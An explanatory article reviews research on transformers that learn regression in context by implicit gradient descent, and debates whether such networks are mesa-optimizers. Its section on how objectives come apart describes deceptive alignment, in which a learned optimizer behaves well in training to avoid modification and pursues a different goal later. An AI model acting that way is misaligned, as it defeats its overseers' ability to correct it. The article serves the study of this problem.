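# In-context learning research on transformers as learned optimizers, and what it shows about mesa-optimization

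## In-context learning and the idea of a learned optimizer

In-context learning occurs when a neural network improves at a task by using examples or feedback in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, if someone gives a language model five English words with their French translations, then a sixth English word alone, the model usually supplies the sixth translation. Since 2022, researchers have trained small networks on simple prediction tasks and found that some of these networks process the examples in their input much as a standard learning algorithm would.

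That finding bears on an older concern in AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that no programmer chose. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Whether the small networks are mesa-optimizers in that sense, and whether that would be cause for worry, depends on details of the networks and of the definition.

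### Training and prompting

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. Training needs a loss function L(θ), which measures how badly the network does on the training data. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

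θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training repeats the step many thousands of times on different portions of the data. For a language model, the data is text split into words or word fragments called tokens, and the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the token that came next. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model turns a prompt into an output by a forward pass, a single run of the computation from input to output.

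Until about 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put the examples in the prompt of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. A few-shot prompt contained as many solved examples as fit in the model's 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unsolved case. A one-shot prompt gave a single example, and a zero-shot prompt gave only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer without looking anything up, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was higher than those of fine-tuned models that also couldn't look anything up. Larger models gained more from each added example, though even the largest did poorly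 on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Brown and colleagues described training as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within the forward pass. In a footnote, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognizes one it met in training. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues developed something close to the recognition view. On their account, a model trained on long, coherent documents has to infer the hidden concept a document is about, and it treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about a concept they share. They built a small artificial dataset with that structure and found in-context learning in both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network.

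### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors, as the layers update them, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so later layers can use that result unless some layer removes it. An attention layer moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, that normally follows it works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into predictions.

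Write hᵢ for the stream's vector at token i. An attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, multiplies each vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query qᵢ = Qhᵢ, a key kᵢ = Khᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vhᵢ. The inner product qᵢ·kⱼ scores how relevant token j is to token i. In ordinary attention a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (a constant scaling factor is left out here):

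aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix O, and adds the result to the stream: hᵢ ← hᵢ + O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. In a model like GPT-3, the sums run over the current token and those before it. A layer has several heads working in parallel.

Linear self-attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + O Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ

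Removing the softmax changes what the layer can compute. Softmax weights sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Linear weights can be negative or of any size, and each token contributes independently. If every token in the prompt appeared twice, softmax attention would return the same average, while linear attention would return double the sum. The linear sum can also be written as (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)qᵢ. The part in brackets is a matrix made entirely from the prompt, and the layer applies it to the query much as a trained network applies its weights to an input. This is why theorists like linear attention, even though GPT-3 and most of its successors kept the softmax.

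### Regression as a test problem

Language is a poor place to look for a learning algorithm inside a network, because nobody can write down the best possible answer to a prompt. Linear regression has no such drawback. The data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each xᵢ is a vector and each yᵢ a number equal to w·xᵢ plus some random noise. The learner has to estimate the hidden vector w. The standard measure of a bad fit is the squared error:

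L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

A step of gradient descent on this loss is

w ← w + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

so each example pulls the estimate in proportion to how wrongly the current estimate predicts it. Take the two pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which w = 2 fits exactly. From w = 0 with η = 0.1, the estimate goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and closes in on 2.

When the data are noisy, the closest fit to the examples is seldom the best predictor. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights, and minimizes Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². It has an exact solution:

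ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is the table whose rows are the inputs, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix. In the small example, λ = 1 gives 1.67 instead of 2. If the components of w are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², then λ = σ²/τ² gives the lowest expected error any method can reach. The formula then gives the Bayesian answer, which is the average of all possible w weighted by their probability given the data. So "the network does Bayesian inference" and "the network minimizes a loss" can describe the same calculation, and the view of Xie and colleagues can be compatible with the optimizer view.

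In a typical experiment, researchers draw a fresh w for every prompt, show the network the pairs and one further input, and train it on the squared error of its prediction for that input. The network's own weights θ change only in training, so they cannot store the regression weights w, which differ from prompt to prompt. The network therefore has to compute something equivalent to w during the forward pass. In this setting, researchers matched a trained layer of linear self-attention to a single step of gradient descent.

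### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights, and so does a chess program that compares lines of play. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the search for a good design was done by its designer.

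The definition concerns the algorithm inside a system, so good performance can't establish that the system is an optimizer. Establishing that requires mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. Its tools were weak in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues also conceded that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed. The tools have improved considerably, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

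When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the network is called a mesa-optimizer. The term describes the kind of algorithm the whole network runs, not a separate agent inside it. The training algorithm is the base optimizer, and the base objective is the loss or reward it uses to select weights. The mesa-objective is what the network's own search uses to score candidates. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective arises in training because it led to good results there.

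Regression shows that the definition is hard to apply. If a network ran gradient descent on the prompt's examples, the obvious candidate for its mesa-objective would be the squared error on those examples. But the update formula above moves the estimate in a direction that reduces this error without ever computing it, so a strict reader could deny that the objective is "explicitly represented". A network that used the exact ridge formula would reach the minimum without anything that looks like search.

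Hubinger and colleagues used biological evolution to illustrate the two objectives. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, and it produced human brains, which plan and choose for ends of their own. People who decide to have no children do badly by evolution's standard. They warn in a footnote that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny, but others have relied on it more heavily, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objected that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that evolution starts each brain's learning from scratch and lets it run for billions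 of steps before taking one step itself, and that nobody trains AI systems that way. The example does show that selection for one thing can produce a creature that cares about another, but it gives little guidance on how often this would happen in machine learning.

### Why training might produce one

The main argument of Hubinger and colleagues starts from variety. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for its own policy, and the base optimizer has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of search when it runs costs f(x). What is left of the budget goes into ready-made responses, spread over all N situations, while the network's own search goes wholly into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore receives

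(P − f(x))/N + x

*Risks from Learned Optimization* models an environment with N distinct tasks. In this model, an extra bit of search inside the network is worthwhile if it takes fewer than N bits of optimization to build. Training should therefore build more search into the network as the environment becomes more varied. The paper rightly calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but regression prompts that each use a new weight vector w come close to its extreme case.

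Their other main argument is about compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn in a long maze. They also suggested that systems that have to predict people might learn to optimize, because people often act as optimizers. The idea may be relevant to models trained on human text, though they offered no evidence for it.

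There are also reasons to doubt that training produces optimizers. A penalty on running time favours stored rules of thumb over search. Gradient descent also improves a network by small local changes, so it can find an optimizer only if partly built versions already help. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished blog post, develops this last objection. It argues that a transformer uses each weight once per forward pass, so a search that loops ten times needs ten copies of its step in successive layers, and gradient descent has no obvious way to coordinate them. The writer first thought the gradient-descent result refuted this objection, then decided that a simplified one-layer network trained on very particular problems was too special a case to count. One commenter replied that attention is already close to a gradient step by default, so each layer has little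 to discover. Another pointed out that models that write out long chains of reasoning run many forward passes, which resembles a loop. Both replies seem right, but neither shows whether training finds more general kinds of search.

### How the objectives can come apart

The inner alignment problem is how to make the mesa-objective agree with the base objective, including in situations unlike training. Outer alignment is about making the base objective agree with what the programmers intended. The inner problem arises because training selects a network for its behaviour on the training data, and many objectives can lead to the same behaviour there. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that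 are not doors, it may navigate just as skilfully to the wrong thing. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but would not do so reliably elsewhere.

Proxy alignment is the variety that matters most for the later experiments. In proxy alignment, the network optimizes a proxy that correlates with the base objective in training. A cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. One that maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner will also clean well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Training may favor proxies because the network doesn't have to compute how each action affects the base objective. Similarly, humans feel pain directly, without having to reason that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce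 their number of descendants.

Two further varieties arise from the network's limitations. In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so it optimizes something close to it. In suboptimality alignment, a flaw in the network's reasoning happens to produce the right behaviour. The paper's example is a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because its model of the world wrongly predicts that dirt ceases to exist when swept up, so it would stop cleaning if that error were corrected.

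Deceptive alignment is the case that worried them most. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer has a different objective but performs well on the base objective in training, because good performance keeps the training process from changing it. They illustrate this with a robot on a small grid that runs for five episodes, with weight updates possible only after the first two. Training rewards corner A, and the mesa-objective counts visits to corner B across all five. Going to B at once yields a single visit, since an update then redirects the robot to A for good. Going to A twice and then to B yields three. Three conditions have to hold for such a strategy to make sense:

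- the mesa-objective extends across weight updates;
- the network has a model of the fact that training selects it for a certain objective, and of what that objective is;
- the network's model of its situation includes an eventual end to the threat of modification.

### Three claims in one argument

The case for concern combines the claims that learned optimizers arise in training, that their objectives differ from the training objective, and that this difference is dangerous. Evidence for one of these claims may have very little bearing on the others.

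Research on in-context learning is most relevant to the question of whether learned optimizers arise. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought that producing it sooner would probably take an artificial setup. They regarded networks trained to learn from reward without weight changes as the closest existing thing to mesa-optimization. Regression prompts are certainly artificial, but a clear case of gradient descent inside a network trained on them would still show that learned optimizers can arise, at least for readers who accept gradient descent on a prompt as search.

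In one sense, the inner and base objectives are almost guaranteed to differ. In a regression experiment, the base objective is the error on the unseen example, averaged over all prompts, whereas the loss minimized inside the network covers only the examples in a single prompt. Ridge regression exists because these two quantities diverge under noise. But every learning method has this gap, and training can reduce the resulting error by selecting a good penalty. Pseudo-alignment also requires an inner objective that keeps guiding a capable system in new situations, towards results that score badly on the base objective. To detect it, researchers have to test the network outside its training distribution and show that its errors consistently serve a different objective, since a loss of accuracy alone would not be enough.

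To be dangerous, a learned optimizer needs an objective that extends beyond the forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues singled out optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, and their scenarios concern consequentialist optimizers, which choose outputs by their predicted effects on the world. They called their work speculative and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. A network that fits a line to twenty points and returns a number has no representation of how its output affects the world. It fails even the first condition for deceptive alignment, because the loss it minimizes is specific to one prompt and does not carry over to the next.

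## A single attention layer that performs one step of gradient descent

The first experiments with regression prompts tested whether a transformer could learn to do regression from its input. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a network based on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, using numbers instead of text. For every prompt they drew a fresh hidden vector w and fresh inputs xᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions, set yᵢ = w·xᵢ without noise, and arranged the numbers as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, .... The network predicted each y from its x and the pairs before it, and the training loss was the mean squared error over these predictions. Training took 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, for a total of 32 million hidden vectors.

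With 20 examples, least squares (ridge regression without the penalty) recovers w exactly, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. The trained transformer came close, with a squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. Garg and colleagues checked whether the network could have done this by storing hidden vectors from training and picking one that fits. Even the best of 32 million stored vectors would leave an error of around 0.2. When they trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, the best stored one would have left an error of about 0.5, but the network's error stayed about as low as before. Memorization therefore can't explain its accuracy. Similar networks learned small neural networks and decision trees from examples, and on the trees they beat the standard tree-fitting methods.

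Garg and colleagues compared their 12-layer transformer with simple methods, including one that estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. This amounts to one step of gradient descent from w = 0. It did far worse than the transformer, so the transformer must compute more than one step.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that ordinary least squares also counts as an in-context learner, since it takes a set of examples and returns predictions. The transformer is unusual because training on a distribution of prompts produced its procedure, which nobody wrote by hand.

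Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify that procedure. They trained transformers on problems in 8 dimensions, with 40 pairs per prompt, and compared the networks' predictions and implied weights with those of textbook methods. To find the implied weights, they gave the network many new inputs after the same examples and fitted a linear function to its answers. Their best network had 16 layers, and its squared difference from least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The match held even with fewer than 8 examples, where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the least-squares solution is the shortest of them. When they added noise, the closest match became ridge regression with the penalty σ²/τ², which is the Bayesian answer.

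Among the smaller networks, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with a single layer were closest to one step of gradient descent, "though not well-approximated in an absolute sense". Akyürek and colleagues also used probes, which are small networks trained to predict a given quantity from the internal vectors of a larger one. In a trained transformer, the probes could recover the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. We would expect that order from either gradient descent or the exact formula, so it doesn't distinguish between them. A probe can also recover information that the network never uses.

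The same paper proves that a transformer can in principle carry out gradient descent. The proof breaks one step, on one example, into a sequence of nine simple operations such as copying and multiplying, each of which takes a layer. Nine layers is a lot for such a small update, and training would be unlikely to find this construction. A much shorter one appeared a month later.

### Changing the targets instead of the weights

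During a forward pass, a transformer can change only the vectors for its tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) noticed that for a linear model, a change in the weights has the same effect as a change in the data. The layer can therefore edit the targets instead of the weights.

Take half the mean squared error over n examples as the loss:

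L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes w by

Δw = −(η/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

After that step, the model's error on example i is

(w + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ = w·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ)

The left side is the error of the new weights on the old target, and the right side is the error of the old weights on a new target, yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ. These errors are equal for every example, so an algorithm can get the same loss by leaving w unchanged and subtracting Δw·xᵢ from each target. If w starts at zero, the new target is yᵢ minus the updated weights' prediction.

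Linear self-attention can do this subtraction in one layer. Put each pair into a single token, hᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and put a zero where the query's answer belongs, so that its token is (x_q, 0). Now choose the layer's matrices as follows:

- Q and K keep the x part of a token and erase the y part, so the score between tokens i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ.
- V keeps the y part and erases the x part, so the value of token j is yⱼ.
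- O multiplies the result by −η/n and writes it to the y part.

The layer adds its output to each token, so the x part stays the same and the y part becomes

yᵢ ← yᵢ − (η/n) Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) yⱼ

Starting from w = 0, the gradient step is Δw = (η/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ, and the sum in the update equals Δw·xᵢ, so the layer changes every target as the gradient step requires. The same update takes the y part of the query's token from zero to −Δw·x_q, and flipping the sign gives the prediction that the updated weights would make. The query adds nothing to the sums because its own value is zero. The network never computes the vector Δw itself, because the layer works only with inner products between inputs.

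A prompt with one-dimensional inputs shows both routes. The pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and the step size is 0.2. At w = 0 the errors are −2 and −4, so the gradient is

½ × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5

The new weight is 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the prediction for the query is 3. The attention layer has η/n = 0.1. Its scores for the query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and its prediction is

0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3

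The targets of the two examples fall from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2. The loss of w = 0 on these new targets is 1.25, the same as the loss of w = 1 on the old ones. Least squares gives w = 2 and a prediction of 6, so one step goes halfway from w = 0 to the least-squares solution. A second layer of the same kind would take a second step from the new targets, which is why the construction matters for deeper networks.

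### Whether training finds the construction

Transformers can represent many algorithms that training never finds, so the existence of suitable matrices is weak evidence that a trained layer performs gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear self-attention on regression prompts, starting from random matrices, and compared it with a linear model after one step of gradient descent. The trained layer's loss fell to match the linear model's, and the difference between their predictions shrank towards zero during training.

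The paper also compares the sensitivity of the trained layer with that of the gradient step. Sensitivity is the derivative of a model's prediction with respect to the query, or how much the prediction changes when the query changes slightly. For a linear model this derivative is the weight vector (1 in the worked example), so comparing sensitivities amounts to comparing the weights each method in effect inferred from the prompt. The cosine between the two vectors rose to 1, which means they pointed in the same direction. Together with the matching predictions, this is strong evidence that the trained layer and the gradient step are nearly the same function of the query.

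Von Oswald and colleagues also interpolated between the trained weights and the constructed ones, and the resulting layer performed as well as either original. Averaging the weights of two networks that do the same job in different ways usually produces a network that performs worse than either, so this result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than any match in predictions.

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critical essay by the forum writer Blaine, examines each of these plots and accepts the one-layer result. Blaine adds that the shared loss settles at around 0.20, well above zero. The trained layer and the single step of gradient descent are therefore both poor regression methods. The two also continued to match when prompts contained 5 to 50 examples, though training used only 10, and when the inputs were larger than any in training.

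The agreement is weaker for the softmax attention that language models use. Blaine reads the plots as showing that the cosine for softmax layers comes close to 1 in one case but never reaches it. *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the results "pretty much hold" for softmax because a softmax can be made nearly linear. In the worked example, the layer gives the two targets weights of 0.3 and 0.6. If the query were −3, it would need weights of −0.3 and −0.6, and a softmax can't produce negative weights. Two softmax heads with opposite scores can get around this if the second is subtracted from the first. When the scores are small, the difference between their weights for token j is roughly (2/n)(sⱼ − s̄), where sⱼ is the token's score in the first head and s̄ is that head's average score. For inputs that average to zero, this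 is close to what linear attention computes, so softmax attention can approximate the gradient step, but only with an extra head.

The construction also requires each token to contain both xᵢ and yᵢ. If the prompt lists them as separate tokens, as text would, a single attention layer can't weight yᵢ by xᵢ·x_q, because no token contains both. This may well be why the one-layer networks of Akyürek and colleagues, who listed them separately, matched a gradient step so loosely. Von Oswald and colleagues added a second layer. They found that the first layer learned to copy each token's content to its neighbour, and that the network's loss was then consistent with one gradient step.

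For nonlinear regression, they put an MLP before the attention layer. The trained network behaved much like an MLP that turns inputs into useful features, followed by one gradient step on a linear model of those features. Blaine notes that here, too, the cosine stays below 1.

### Why one step is the best a single layer can do

Two papers explain why training produces a layer that performs a step of gradient descent. In *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner ...*, Mahankali and colleagues (2023) prove that a single linear self-attention layer can do no better than such a step. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) study a more general version, in which the layer also rescales the step according to the distribution of the data.

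The core of the argument is short if we assume that all inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero, that the components of w are independent with mean zero and variance 1, that w and −w are equally likely, and that any noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The loss is the squared error on the query, averaged over all possible prompts.

For any choice of Q, K, V and O, the number that the layer writes into the query's answer slot is a sum of products. Some of the products contain one target yᵢ, some contain two, and some contain none. Now reverse the sign of w and of the noise. Every target changes sign, and so does the correct answer. The products with one target change sign as well, but those with two or none stay exactly as they were. Because the reversed prompt is just as likely as the original, those unchanged products can't carry any information about the answer, and on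 average they only add error. The best layer sets them to zero. What remains always has the form

prediction = x_q · Γ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where Γ is a matrix fixed in training. If Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is one step of gradient descent from w = 0.

When the inputs have variance 1 in each of d dimensions and are uncorrelated, minimizing the loss over all possible Γ gives

Γ = I / (n + d + 1 + σ²)

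So the best possible layer takes a plain gradient step. The step is shorter than it would be if the sum were simply averaged (a factor of 1/n), because the inputs in a finite prompt are correlated by chance, which distorts the sum. The same calculation shows that, without noise, the remaining error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) on the scale that Garg and colleagues used. For their prompts, with d = 20 dimensions and n = 40 examples, this is 0.34, while their 12-layer transformer reached 0.0006.

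If some directions of the input vary more than others, with covariance matrix Λ, the best choice becomes

Γ = [(n + 1)Λ + (tr Λ + σ²)I]⁻¹

where tr Λ is the sum of the variances. This is a preconditioned step, meaning that it is shorter in some directions than in others so that the fit improves more evenly. With two input variables whose variances are 4 and 1, and ten noiseless examples, the factor is 1/49 for the first and 1/16 for the second. Had the layer been able to use the inverse of XᵀX for the prompt in front of it, a single step would have reached the least-squares answer exactly. But Γ belongs to the trained weights, so it can only reflect what prompts are like on average. For two noiseless examples in one dimension, the best factor is 1/4. On the worked example it would predict 7.5 where the right answer is 6, because inputs of 1 and 2 are larger than usual.

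The proof assumes linear attention, the paired tokens, and a distribution of tasks in which w and −w are equally likely, which limits how far it applies to other networks. It also covers only the lowest point of the training loss, so experiments are still needed to test whether training reaches that point.

The argument clears up one of Blaine's objections, which is that a one-layer linear transformer is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so representing a gradient step is "almost a given". The equivalence is wrong because the layer, though linear in the query, multiplies the query by inputs and targets from the prompt. If every number in the worked example is doubled, the prediction goes from 3 to 24, whereas a single matrix multiplication would give 6. But the conclusion is nearly right. Once the useless products are gone, a single layer can only compute a gradient step with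 some choice of Γ, so there was hardly anything else useful for training to find.

### The dispute over whether this is a mesa-optimizer

The LessWrong post about the paper started a long argument in the comments. One commenter, davidad, wrote that the result was "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The first version of the paper's abstract had said only that trained transformers implement gradient descent in their forward pass. In a later version, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that the transformers become mesa-optimizers.

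Another commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that the layer has no objective that anyone could exchange for another. In nostalgebraist's view, an optimizer should be retargetable, meaning that its search procedure stays the same when the objective changes. The software that trains neural networks meets this standard, since programmers can give it a new loss and it will compute and follow the new gradient. The attention layer contains only a fixed formula for the gradient of squared error. Nostalgebraist considered it "vacuous" to call such a layer an optimizer, because for any program one can invent a function that its behaviour maximizes.

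Suppose we wanted the layer in the worked example to reduce the average absolute error instead of the squared error. The gradient at w = 0 would then depend on the targets only through their signs. A step of the same size would give w = 0.3 and a prediction of 0.9. No choice of Q, K, V and O makes a linear attention layer do this for every prompt, because the layer can multiply a target by other numbers but can't reduce it to its sign.

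One can also invent a rival objective of the kind that nostalgebraist had in mind. The function

F(w) = ½‖w‖² − (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (w·xᵢ)

has its exact minimum at the weights that the layer's single step produces. In the worked example, F(w) = ½w² − w, which is lowest at w = 1. So one could equally well describe the layer as going part of the way down the squared error or all the way down F. Nothing inside the layer favours one description over the other. A network that kept going over many steps would at least show where it was heading.

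The length of the step also fits the first description poorly. With 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, the factor that gives the best predictions for the query is 1/61, or about 0.0164, while the factor that would most reduce the squared error on the prompt's own examples is about 0.0133. Training converges to 1/61, the better factor for the base objective. So if the squared error on the examples is the layer's mesa-objective, the base objective still determines the length of the step that reduces it.

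Retargetability is a demanding test, and it isn't clear exactly what would pass it. In reply to nostalgebraist, one commenter asked about a transformer that could switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or one in which changing a single internal number would switch the loss. The commenter also asked how much of a circuit could be replaced before it counted as a new one, and suspected that there was no sharp cutoff, as with most definitions in the field. The attention layer is close to these examples. If an MLP in front of it replaced each target with its sign, the same layer would take the gradient step for absolute error. But someone would have to train or install that MLP, and the layer can't switch losses by itself.

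Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer does not require retargetability. One commenter quoted it and argued that davidad had used the term the same way. Nostalgebraist replied that the layer lacked the explicitly represented objective that the definition requires. A single layer also has trouble meeting the definition's other requirement, search. It produces one candidate for w from a fixed starting point, and never scores it or compares it with anything. Repeated gradient steps move through many candidates, but a single step is closer to a formula. The one-layer network is therefore not a mesa-optimizer under the original definition, and davidad's claim has to rest on networks that repeat the step.

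A different objection was about danger. The person who raised it agreed that the network was running an optimization process, but argued that most of the worry about optimizers depends on what they optimize. Minimizing a function like (x² − 2)², which doesn't involve the real-world consequences of the network's output, gives the network no reason to seek power or resources.

The reply to this objection was that it defines "optimizer" too narrowly. If only power-seeking consequentialists count, then gradient descent on a network's weights isn't an optimizer either, because it follows a formula for reducing a loss and doesn't model the world. Yet it is the standard example of an optimizer, and the theory of mesa-optimization starts from it. The objector responded that training is indeed mostly harmless unless something connects it to the consequences of different policies. Training a model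 on a fixed set of data probably produces an imitation of that data rather than a search for powerful new policies.

The answer succeeds as an argument about the word "optimizer". Neither the training algorithm nor the attention layer meets the standard of consequentialism, so that standard can't be what separates an optimizer from everything else. Retargetability is the more useful test because the training algorithm passes it and the layer fails. But the objector was right about safety, since optimizing a squared error further would only make the layer's prediction more accurate.

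The result might still remove an argument on the other side. A commenter who defended davidad's claim conceded that these networks optimize nothing except the fit to the data in the prompt, but thought the finding mattered because sceptics had said that an internal optimization algorithm was too inefficient or unnatural for training to produce. The paper had no evidence on the separate question of whether training would favour consequentialist optimizers.

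One layer can't support even this claim, because the sceptical case in *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* was about algorithms that loop, and one gradient step contains no loop. Von Oswald joined the discussion and claimed less than some of his readers did. He agreed that the paper explained the inner workings only of transformers made entirely of self-attention, and said he tried to claim this only for the simple problems it had studied.

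## Deeper transformers trained on regression, and the dispute over their algorithm

One layer of linear self-attention can implement one step of gradient descent, so K layers can implement K steps. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several layers, the networks usually predicted better than gradient descent with the same number of steps, even with the best step size.

### Layers that also change the inputs

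To explain the difference, von Oswald and colleagues proposed a variant of gradient descent that they named GD++. Each layer updates the targets as before, but it also changes every input, including the query:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ) xᵢ = (I − γXᵀX) xⱼ

Training sets the value of γ. One attention head can make both updates, because it already computes the scores xᵢ·xⱼ and only has to pass on the inputs along with the targets.

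The change to the inputs acts as preconditioning. The speed of gradient descent depends on the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the inputs vary in different directions. A step short enough for the direction with the most variation is too short for the one with the least, so progress is slow when the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, is high. GD++ turns each eigenvalue λ into λ(1 − γλ)². If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 and γ is 0.05, they become 2.5 and 0.90, and κ falls from 10 to 2.8. With the best fixed step size, each gradient step leaves at most a fraction (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) of the error, so this bound falls from 0.82 to 0.47. The examples remain usable because the query changes in the same way as the other inputs. If γ is too large, however, the layer can erase a direction, as it does here at γ = 0.1, when the eigenvalue 10 becomes zero.

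GD++ adapts to each prompt because it uses XᵀX, which is computed from the prompt, whereas a single layer's matrix Γ is fixed. Blaine asked why GD++ should appear in two-layer networks but not in one-layer ones. GD++ changes the inputs, and only a later layer can use the changed inputs.

The evidence for GD++ is strongest in a network that applies one layer twice. Its predictions and sensitivities matched those of GD++ with a single η and γ, and averaging its weights with constructed GD++ weights did not raise the loss. The learned γ fell from 0.179 for prompts of 10 examples to 0.029 for prompts of 100, as expected, because XᵀX grows with the number of examples. For a network with five separate layers, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune η and γ for each layer, 10 parameters in all. The predictions matched again, but averaging the weights raised the loss.

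Softmax attention and layer normalization, both standard in transformers, made the match with gradient descent worse. Softmax layers needed a second head to come close to a gradient step, and after training the unwanted parts of the two heads' score matrices almost cancelled. Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size, which discards information about how large the inputs and targets were, and networks that used it did worse than gradient descent. A 12-layer network with MLPs and four linear heads per layer still closely resembled GD++.

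### Convergence like Newton's method

Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which for squared error is the matrix S = XᵀX. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that deep transformers behave like second-order methods. Their main comparison was with iterative Newton, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

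M ← 2M − MSM, with w = MXᵀy

In one dimension with S = 4, the correct M is 0.25. Starting from 0.1, iterative Newton produces estimates of 0.16, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative error begins at 0.6, and each iteration squares it. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the error by 0.6 at each step, so it needs 16 steps to match Newton's four iterations. In general, to reach an error of ε, gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, while iterative Newton needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε).

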